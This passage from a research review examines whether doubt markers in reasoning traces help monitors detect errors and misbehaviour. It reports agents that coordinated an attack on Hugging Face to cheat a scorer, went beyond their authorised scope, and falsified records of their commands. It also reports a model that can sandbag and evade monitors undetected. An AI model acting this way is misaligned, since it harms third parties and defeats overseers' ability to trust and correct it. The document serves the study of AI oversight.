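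In 61% of the responses with reasoning on, the model was at every point more likely than not to reach the correct answer, compared with 24% with reasoning off. Du and colleagues infer that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. This goes too far, because V(s) includes all the reasoning still to come. A model that always multiplies correctly on paper has a value near 1 before it writes anything, even though it may need every line of working. The figure does show that many doubts appear in traces that were already likely to end in a correct answer.

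### Judges that try to find the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could identify the consequential steps. They gave four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the question, the reference answer, the whole response and one step, and asked them to estimate that step's advantage. This task was easier than monitoring a response as it is being written, because the models were shown how the response ended.

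The judges still did badly at ranking consequential steps above the rest. On the scale the researchers used, a random ranking scores about 0.02, and measurement noise would limit even a perfect judge to about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on the main problem sets and 0.080 on a further one. The researchers also trained critics by fitting versions of the same four models to the measured probabilities. The table shows how many of the steps in the three stronger critics' top 0.5% were consequential. The ceiling is a cautious estimate of what measurement noise allows, so a critic can exceed it.

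| Responses | Problem sets | Flagged steps that were consequential | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Same as in training | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Incorrect | New | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct | Same as in training | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct | New | 18–29% | 56% |

In wrong responses, critics could often identify the step that decided the outcome, perhaps because that step was frequently the one that stated the final answer. But in correct responses, most of the steps they picked had not affected the outcome. A doubt that changed the outcome of a correct response would have rescued the answer, so an overseer who relies on reading to distinguish such rescues from routine checking will often be wrong.

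The largest critic did about as well as the smallest, which Du and colleagues take as a hint that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter in correct responses. This evidence is weak because the training data came from just 150 problems and none of the judges was a frontier model. But there is good reason to expect some limit, since a step's advantage depends on what the model would have written otherwise, and a single trace doesn't contain that.

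The amount of visible backtracking is also a poor guide to whether a weaker reader can follow a trace. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models growing portions of correct traces from 12 open models and recorded how often the small models could then finish the problem. Traces from Kimi-K2-Thinking helped the most and those from a distilled R1 model were among the least helpful, though both models backtracked a lot. Across all 12 models, the published rankings imply a correlation of only about 0.3 between backtracking and helpfulness, which could easily be chance. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness. The researchers also found some evidence that helpfulness on this test predicts how well weak monitors can verify mathematical and logical traces, so a weak overseer can't count on a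 strong model's trace being easy to check.

### More asserted checking, more false alarms

Overseers may also react to the mere appearance of care. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five language models acting as quality reviewers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, and the reviewer accepted or rejected the recommendation. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the other half broke exactly one criterion. In one task, the user wanted a reasonably priced French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The faulty recommendation was in a higher price tier, and a review on screen complained of an $80 meal.

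The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account of its work. There were four versions: no account, a four-step summary, a walkthrough in which the assistant declared each criterion satisfied, and a walkthrough in which it also claimed to have re-examined one criterion. In the faulty cases, this was the criterion the restaurant violated. They also varied whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name. The analysis covers 4,551 judgments.

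Reviewers rejected between 99.3% and 100% of the faulty recommendations whichever account they saw, even when it included an assurance like "I re-examined the budget evidence". In 98% of these cases, they correctly named the violated criterion. But three of the five reviewers also rejected many more correct recommendations when the account was more elaborate. The table gives the share of correct recommendations rejected with no account and with the fullest one.

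| Reviewer | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed little. Without labels, their rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but the researchers could not rule out that the account had no effect on either reviewer. With labels, their rates stayed flat.

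The likelihood ratio of a rejection is the share of faulty recommendations the overseer rejects divided by the share of sound ones it rejects. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected almost every faulty recommendation. Without labels, it also rejected about 58% of sound ones when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the fullest one. The ratio therefore fell from about 1/0.58 = 1.7 to 1/0.96 = 1.04, which made a rejection almost useless as evidence of a fault. The model's average confidence was nearly the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

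Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe the change as a shift in the criterion (c) that left sensitivity (d') intact. Over all five reviewers without labels, c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 and d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The rise in false alarms strongly supports the fall in c, but the d' values are less reliable. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z value, so the researchers applied a standard correction that depends on the number of trials, and the same perfect hit rate in a larger sample would have given a higher d'. Because the errors were so easy to find, the results can't show whether the accounts made the reviewers better or worse at finding them.

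The reasons reviewers gave suggest two causes of wrongful rejections. Without labels, reviewers said in about 60% of these rejections that they could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Labels eliminated this complaint. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the reviewer treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. A longer list of claimed checks may give such a reviewer more claims to judge unproven.

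The accounts in this experiment were templated reports of successful checks, with no hesitation, so they resemble "I verified this" more than "wait, is that right?". The evidence against each faulty recommendation was also always visible, which real reasoning traces don't guarantee. The result suggests that visible checking can distort an overseer's verdicts, but it doesn't show which way visible doubt would shift those verdicts.

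### When a trace makes judges too lenient

When weak judges saw real reasoning but no evidence, they erred in the opposite direction. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 general-knowledge questions and got 384 wrong. The table converts the published percentages into each judge's hits (the share of wrong answers it rejected) and false alarms (the share of right answers it rejected). The arrows run from judging the answer alone to judging it with the reasoning.

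| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

When Qwen3-8B could read the reasoning, it accepted 86% of the wrong answers. One of the traces that misled weak judges is about the woman in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The model answering the question settles on the wrong name, writes "Let me make sure", and confirms the name using only its own faulty memory.

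After reading the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The small drops in d' may be noise, since only 116 answers were right, but there is no sign of an improvement. Both judges did agree with the answer key more often, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. The gain seems to come from strictness instead, which raises agreement when three quarters of the answers are wrong. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, leniency raised the Qwen3-8B judge's agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%, although the judge accepted more of the few wrong answers. The same bias can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how many of the answers are wrong.

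Even strong judges were more lenient when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose traces may be more convincing. Tu and colleagues also disrupted traces by inserting true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When they put these at the start of the trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although the answers were the same and 44.8% of them were correct. The judges were evidently responding to how the text flowed as well as to whether the answer was right. They had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them rely more on such impressions.

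Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what the reviewers and judges could check. The restaurant reviewers could compare every claim with a review, and the susceptible ones rejected what they could not confirm. A weak judge that can't say who appears in a music video has nothing to compare the trace with, so it treats a fluent account as evidence. The strong judges could presumably answer more of the questions themselves, and they became stricter, as this explanation predicts. The instructions also differed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues told their reviewers that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims.

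Overseers can still be too lenient when they can see what an agent did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that manipulative reasoning made judges rate web-browsing agents as more successful, even though the judges could also see the agents' actions and screenshots. An overseer's bias therefore has to be measured in the setting where it will be used, on cases where the correct verdict is known.

### From a "wait" to a probability

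In the planted-error test by Kou and colleagues, the late OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint wrote "wait" after 73.7% of faulty steps and 25.4% of clean ones. Suppose that a monitor gives the step it has just read a 20% chance of containing an error. The odds are then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and the appearance or absence of a "wait" changes them as follows:

with "wait": 0.25 × (0.737 / 0.254) = 0.25 × 2.90 = 0.73, a probability of 42%

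without "wait": 0.25 × (0.263 / 0.746) = 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.09, a probability of 8%

The base model's rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, so its likelihood ratios are 2.37 with the marker and 0.66 without it. The table also includes two other starting points.

| Chance of error beforehand | Late checkpoint, "wait" | Late checkpoint, no "wait" | Base model, "wait" | Base model, no "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
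| 2% | 6% | 0.7% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 42% | 8% | 37% | 14% |
| 50% | 74% | 26% | 70% | 40% |

At a 20% starting chance of error, training from the base model to the late checkpoint made a "wait" only slightly stronger evidence of an error, but it made the absence of a "wait" much stronger evidence that there was no error.

Whether the marker should affect what a monitor does depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless review. Suppose that a missed error is *m* times as bad, and that a review always finds the error if there is one. A review is then worthwhile when the odds of an error exceed 1/*m*. For the late checkpoint and a 20% starting chance of an error, the odds are 0.73 with a "wait" and 0.09 without. The marker should therefore change the monitor's decision only when *m* is between about 1.4 and about 11. Above that range, the monitor should review the step whether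 or not the word appears, and below it, a review isn't worthwhile even if the word appears.

Applying the ratio again for every further "wait" would be a mistake. Three of them would multiply the odds by 2.90³ = 24 and turn a 20% chance into 86%, which would be valid only if each "wait" were independent of the others, given whether there was an error. But a model that has written "wait" once may well write it again for the same reason, and the late checkpoint often strings several together.

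The ratio also applies to a single step, not a whole trace. If a clean step has a 25.4% chance of prompting a "wait" and steps are independent, a trace of ten clean steps has a 95% chance of containing at least one, so nearly every trace would contain the word whether or not something had gone wrong. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi similarly found that almost all traces on AIME problems, including the correct ones, contained a backtrack.

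### Why the figures don't transfer

These rates apply to only one checkpoint. A monitor that used the late checkpoint's rates on the base model would estimate the chance of an error after silence at 8%, when it is really 14%. The estimate would be further off for a zero-RL model that never writes "wait". Silence is equally common after that model's faulty and clean steps, so the chance of an error should stay at 20%, but the monitor would lower it to 8%. Even for the right checkpoint, the hit rate may be too high for the model's own mistakes, because the misunderstanding that causes a mistake can also affect the check.

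Rates measured on arithmetic errors can't be used to estimate misbehaviour. When an agent expresses qualms about breaking a rule, it isn't clear whether a monitor should raise or lower its estimate of the probability of misbehaviour. For example, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 agent runs, the agent has an opportunity to cheat in 100.

| Invented runs | Number | With a voiced scruple |
|---|---|---|
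| Opportunity, agent cheats | 30 | 15 |
| Opportunity, agent holds back | 70 | 49 |
| No opportunity | 900 | 9 |

Cheating occurs in 3% of all runs, but in 21% of those with a scruple (15 of 73). For a monitor that doesn't know which runs offered an opportunity to cheat, a scruple is therefore a strong warning sign, mainly because it suggests that there was an opportunity. If the monitor already knows there was one, a scruple should lower its suspicion, because the agent cheats in 30% of all runs with an opportunity but in 23% of those that also contain a scruple.

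### Rules for weighing displayed doubt

The most important rule is to calibrate on the model whose traces are being read, as Kou and colleagues also recommend. This is practical for arithmetic errors, because about 300 faulty and 300 clean steps are enough to measure rates like those of the late checkpoint to within about 5 percentage points, as long as the steps come from different problems. The developer would have to repeat the test after further training or a change of prompt or sampling temperature. If another model reads the traces, it needs its own test on known good and known bad work, because the restaurant reviewers that caught nearly every error still differed greatly in how much correct work they rejected. Calibration can't provide a rate for errors that nobody knows how to plant.

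A second rule is to look at what follows the doubt. In the geometry example, the doubt about point A was specific and led to a changed sign, while the doubt about the "problem setup" was vague. But specificity may not be a reliable sign that a doubt matters, since the judges and critics that Du and colleagues tested could read the whole response and still mostly failed to find the consequential steps in correct answers. The rule works better if the overseer just compares the values or plans before and after the doubt and checks any new value independently. This establishes whether the work is right, which is usually what the overseer needs to know, without a guess at how much the doubt contributed.

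Some influential reflections are spread over more than one passage. When Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly with reasoning on, the probability of its answer rose gradually in 59% of responses and suddenly in 24%. Comparing the text just before and after one "wait" would miss most of a gradual change, so the overseer has to follow the whole argument.

A monitor with measured rates may give silence some weight, as an exception to the rule against taking it as reassurance. When the late OLMo-3 checkpoint didn't write "wait", the chance of an arithmetic error fell from 20% to 8%, though it also wrote no "wait" after 26.3% of the planted errors. Without measured rates, a monitor should give silence no weight, since some models never write the word and others bypass errors without comment. The rule is strictest for misbehaviour. The models that Yan and Hewitt trained on faulty rewards exploited those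 rewards in most outputs, and their traces rarely contained anything for a monitor to flag.

An overseer also should not become less suspicious because an agent voices scruples. The invented runs show that a scruple can be mildly reassuring once the opportunity to cheat is known, but this depends on rates that none of the studies described so far has measured. Training could also change those rates, for example by rewarding traces that sound conscientious. Until the rates are known, it is safer to read "the instructions forbid this" as a sign that the agent knows about the rule and has noticed a way to break it.

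An experiment by Du and colleagues comes closest to testing what such deliberation is worth. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts whose writers most readers had judged to be in the wrong, and asked whether each writer was in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37 cases. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, it sided with the writer in 95 cases, and the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. One trace written with the expert's opinion in the prompt weighs both sides at length, arrives at the expert's verdict and adds "But I need to make sure". The deliberation looks conscientious, but the probability of that verdict stays close to 100% throughout. The case concerns a judgement about someone else's conduct, so it is only an analogy for an agent's scruples about its own.

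When the stakes are high, an overseer should confirm the reading by other means. Resampling is the most direct test of whether a scruple affects what an agent does. The developer restarts the agent many times from just before the scruple and many times from just after it. If the agent breaks the rule in 20 of 50 runs from before the scruple and in 19 of 50 from after it, the scruple had no large effect, but this many runs could miss a smaller one. The test also requires access to the model and a safe copy of its environment. If the agent voices the scruple in almost every run, resampling will show little effect, for the same reason that habitual checks have a low advantage. The developer would then have to remove or reverse the sentence and compare the results.

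Once a developer has built and tested an activation probe, running it takes less compute than resampling because it doesn't need repeated continuations. Agreement between a probe and a resampling test would be more convincing than either result alone.

The simplest confirmation is to check what the agent did. If it wrote that it must not change the tests, comparing the test files before and after the run will show whether it changed them, however sincere the sentence was. This works only for misconduct that leaves a recognisable trace in a single run. A model that slightly favours one company's products when scoring responses may never give a score that looks wrong on its own, so the developer would have to compare average scores over many responses of equal quality to find the bias.

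## Reports from deployed systems: what developers and investigators have seen

Many providers of reasoning models show users a summary instead of the raw trace. The summary may drop a "wait", reword it, or add a doubt that the trace did not contain. Suppose a trace contains six rechecks, five that confirm the answer and one that corrects it. The summary might mention only the correction, or only that the model verified its result. Either summary could be fair, but a reader couldn't tell from it how many reflection markers the trace contained. Hit rates and false-alarm rates measured on raw traces therefore don't apply to summaries.

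Published incident reports have a similar limit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning traces, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased the rest. One paraphrase describes an agent's reasoning about whether a step is ethical and within the scope of its task. A reader can't tell whether the original contained a "wait", or whether it sounded troubled or routine.

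### Doubts about permission in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. These capable agents did real damage over several days, but the case does not show how agents behave in ordinary use by customers.

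The agents often wrote that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues conclude that such concerns very rarely limited what the agents did. The table lists the clearest cases, including the exceptions.

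| What the agent questioned | What it did next |
|---|---|
| Whether to join other agents in activity that looked malicious | Stayed out |
| Whether to use a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines | Apparently restarted and deleted nothing, but kept using stolen credentials |
| Whether to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account | Asked the other agents, and seemed to accept a veto from one that called it social engineering |
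| Whether to go beyond the intended scope | Continued, because the task was impossible and others were doing it |
| Whether to notify someone of a security breach | Noted that there was no user to tell, and told nobody |

By a rough calculation, voiced doubts could have helped a monitor only a little in predicting which agents would join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so at most 53 stayed out or joined late. Suppose that half of the 533 voiced a doubt, and that these 267 agents included all 53, which is the most favourable case for doubt as a sign of restraint. Even then, 214 of the doubters would have joined quickly, so a voiced doubt would have lowered the chance of doing so only from 90% to 80%. This supports the rule against trusting an agent more because it voices scruples.

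The way the transcripts were selected may understate how often doubt stopped agents. The investigators used an AI classifier on 10 to 30 transcripts to find out whether agents knew their behaviour was unintended. They often drew such samples from a set of 285 that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. A larger set they received later contained only transcripts from agents that had used the message board. If doubt made an agent stay away from both the board and Hugging Face, its transcript would be in neither set. The report is good evidence that many agents went ahead despite their doubts, but it can't show how many others stopped because of them.

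It also can't show whether the doubts affected the agents that voiced them. Resampling could test this, but the investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

Agents' doubts about what humans had authorised usually didn't change what they did, but doubts about risks to their own task or about their peers' rules seem to have changed behaviour more readily. One agent had planned an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer, but deleted it after estimating that the experiment was more likely to ruin its own task than to help. Another wanted to replace a shared file for which a teammate was responsible. It wondered whether breaking the team's rule was worse than leaving the file missing, announced a countdown so that others could object, and went ahead when nobody did. This contrast rests on a few selected anecdotes, but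 it suggests that monitoring should take into account what a doubt is about when using it to predict behaviour.

### Who read the traces, and how well

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them and pick out passages. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the account and suggested that it had overstated the problem, partly because the other attacking agents had approved the change. A model with this bias may report an agent's excuse as a real moral concern. The investigators warn that their anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents, and that they could not rule out that Sol had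 deliberately deceived them.

OpenAI also controlled much of the access. The investigators spent six days at its offices, took no payment, and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong criticised the terms as extremely restrictive and called for access like that of official accident investigators. The terms matter more for questions about how common the agents' doubts were than for the finding that those doubts rarely stopped them, since that finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

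In these runs, agents were sometimes more honest in their reasoning than in the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts contained false records of what some commands had done, because agents had found a way to alter those records. All the cases that investigators found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool a scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, yet they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Checking what an agent did therefore requires a record that the agent can't change.

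The investigators don't know why the agents left their reasoning alone. One of their guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, so the agents may have learned not to care whether scorers read them.

### Words that don't mean what they seem to

The quoted reasoning also shows why searching for reflection markers would work badly on these agents. In two snippets, "wait" refers to a pause before acting. One agent notes that part of its team "wanted wait". Another begins a passage with "During wait, emotional check" and then hesitates over whether to sacrifice its remaining budget for an experiment. A program that counted "wait" would flag both passages, even though the word doesn't signal a reconsideration in either.

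Other words had meanings that the agents had developed among themselves. "Poisoned" described an agent that had seen the answer to its task in a way that it expected the scorer to penalise. One agent wrote "We just poisoned ourselves", followed by "Damn", and considered deleting the evidence. The agent was worried about its score, but a reader who didn't know the term could mistake this for remorse.

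The traces also leave out many small words, as in "Need discuss team". Wijk and colleagues found the snippets hard to interpret without their context, and marked parts of their paraphrases as uncertain. A September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI also reported unusual vocabulary in the traces of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

The planted-error test that Kou and colleagues used avoids this problem for arithmetic errors, because it can pick out any word that appears more often after faulty steps, whatever that word means in ordinary English. Doubts about permission are harder to identify, because nobody can plant them in the same way. A reader has to work out what each word means from what the agent does after using it, which takes many transcripts and is most difficult in a new kind of incident.

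### Graders that saw the traces by mistake

Rewards that depend on the trace can distort it, so OpenAI has advised developers against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the traces of frontier models, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless exposed traces to rewards by accident.

During part of the training of several recent OpenAI models, language models that graded training attempts could read the reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader graded 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure and applied it to earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's follow-up analysis, which compared graders that could and could not see the trace and found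 no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. OpenAI's measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied training pressure to models' traces and checked whether various properties changed, including how confident the traces sounded. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The reviewer found the results compelling evidence that the accident had not substantially changed properties of this kind. The accident therefore probably did not make the models noticeably less hesitant in general.

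Training could still have removed a rare kind of doubt from the traces. The reviewer imagines that a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader penalizes only those attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to omit such statements while the rest of its traces and its monitorability score stayed the same. Hesitation about breaking a rule could disappear in the same way if a grader treated it as a sign of bad intent. The traces would still contain "wait" in calculations, so counting reflection markers would not reveal the loss.

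The reviewer put the chance of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%, and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. The review says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI reported only favourable results. OpenAI did share a draft before publication and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

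Anthropic's exposure covered a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of its training. Comparing this 8% with OpenAI's 1.5% doesn't show which exposure did more harm, because the effect depends on how much the traces changed the rewards. A grader that received few traces but penalized every admission of doubt could do more damage than one that received every trace and ignored them all.

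Keeping graders away from traces also doesn't stop a model from copying its predecessors' habits. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, as the reviewer points out, so a model may learn from an earlier model to write traces that reveal little. The training histories of open models show that the habit of writing "wait" can spread this way, and a habit of leaving out doubts presumably could too.

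### Less revealing traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

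The decrease also extends beyond attempts at evasion. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations also show lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage saying that monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

These evaluations test whether a trace reveals misbehaviour, not how often it expresses doubt. A model could stop mentioning its misconduct and still write "wait" throughout its calculations. But a sentence such as "the instructions forbid this" does reveal misbehaviour if the model then breaks the instructions. If Astra leaves out such sentences, their absence from its traces is even less reassuring than their absence from Sol's. The result also weakens an earlier reason for trusting displayed doubt, that models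 had very little control over what they wrote in their traces.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through training to "recognize their mistakes". This describes the training in general and is no reason to believe that any particular "wait" marks a mistake. OpenAI is more careful in the card's section on reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that the section measures only what the model writes in its trace, and the same caution applies to expressions of doubt.

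Astra's architecture has raised a further concern. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes the model's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This allows more computation between one written word and the next, which could weaken the argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text. The experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

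OpenAI treats monitoring as one layer of protection and the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended, as the main one. It reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But weaker monitoring can also reduce the number of flags. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and 40 of Astra's, the flags would fall by half with no improvement in behaviour. Weaker monitoring is probably not the whole explanation, because a monitor that also sees the model's actions would lose less when the traces become less revealing, and OpenAI has other tests that favour Astra. OpenAI would need evidence from outside the trace to find out how much of the fall weaker monitoring explains, and the overview calls for auditing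 methods that look beyond the trace.
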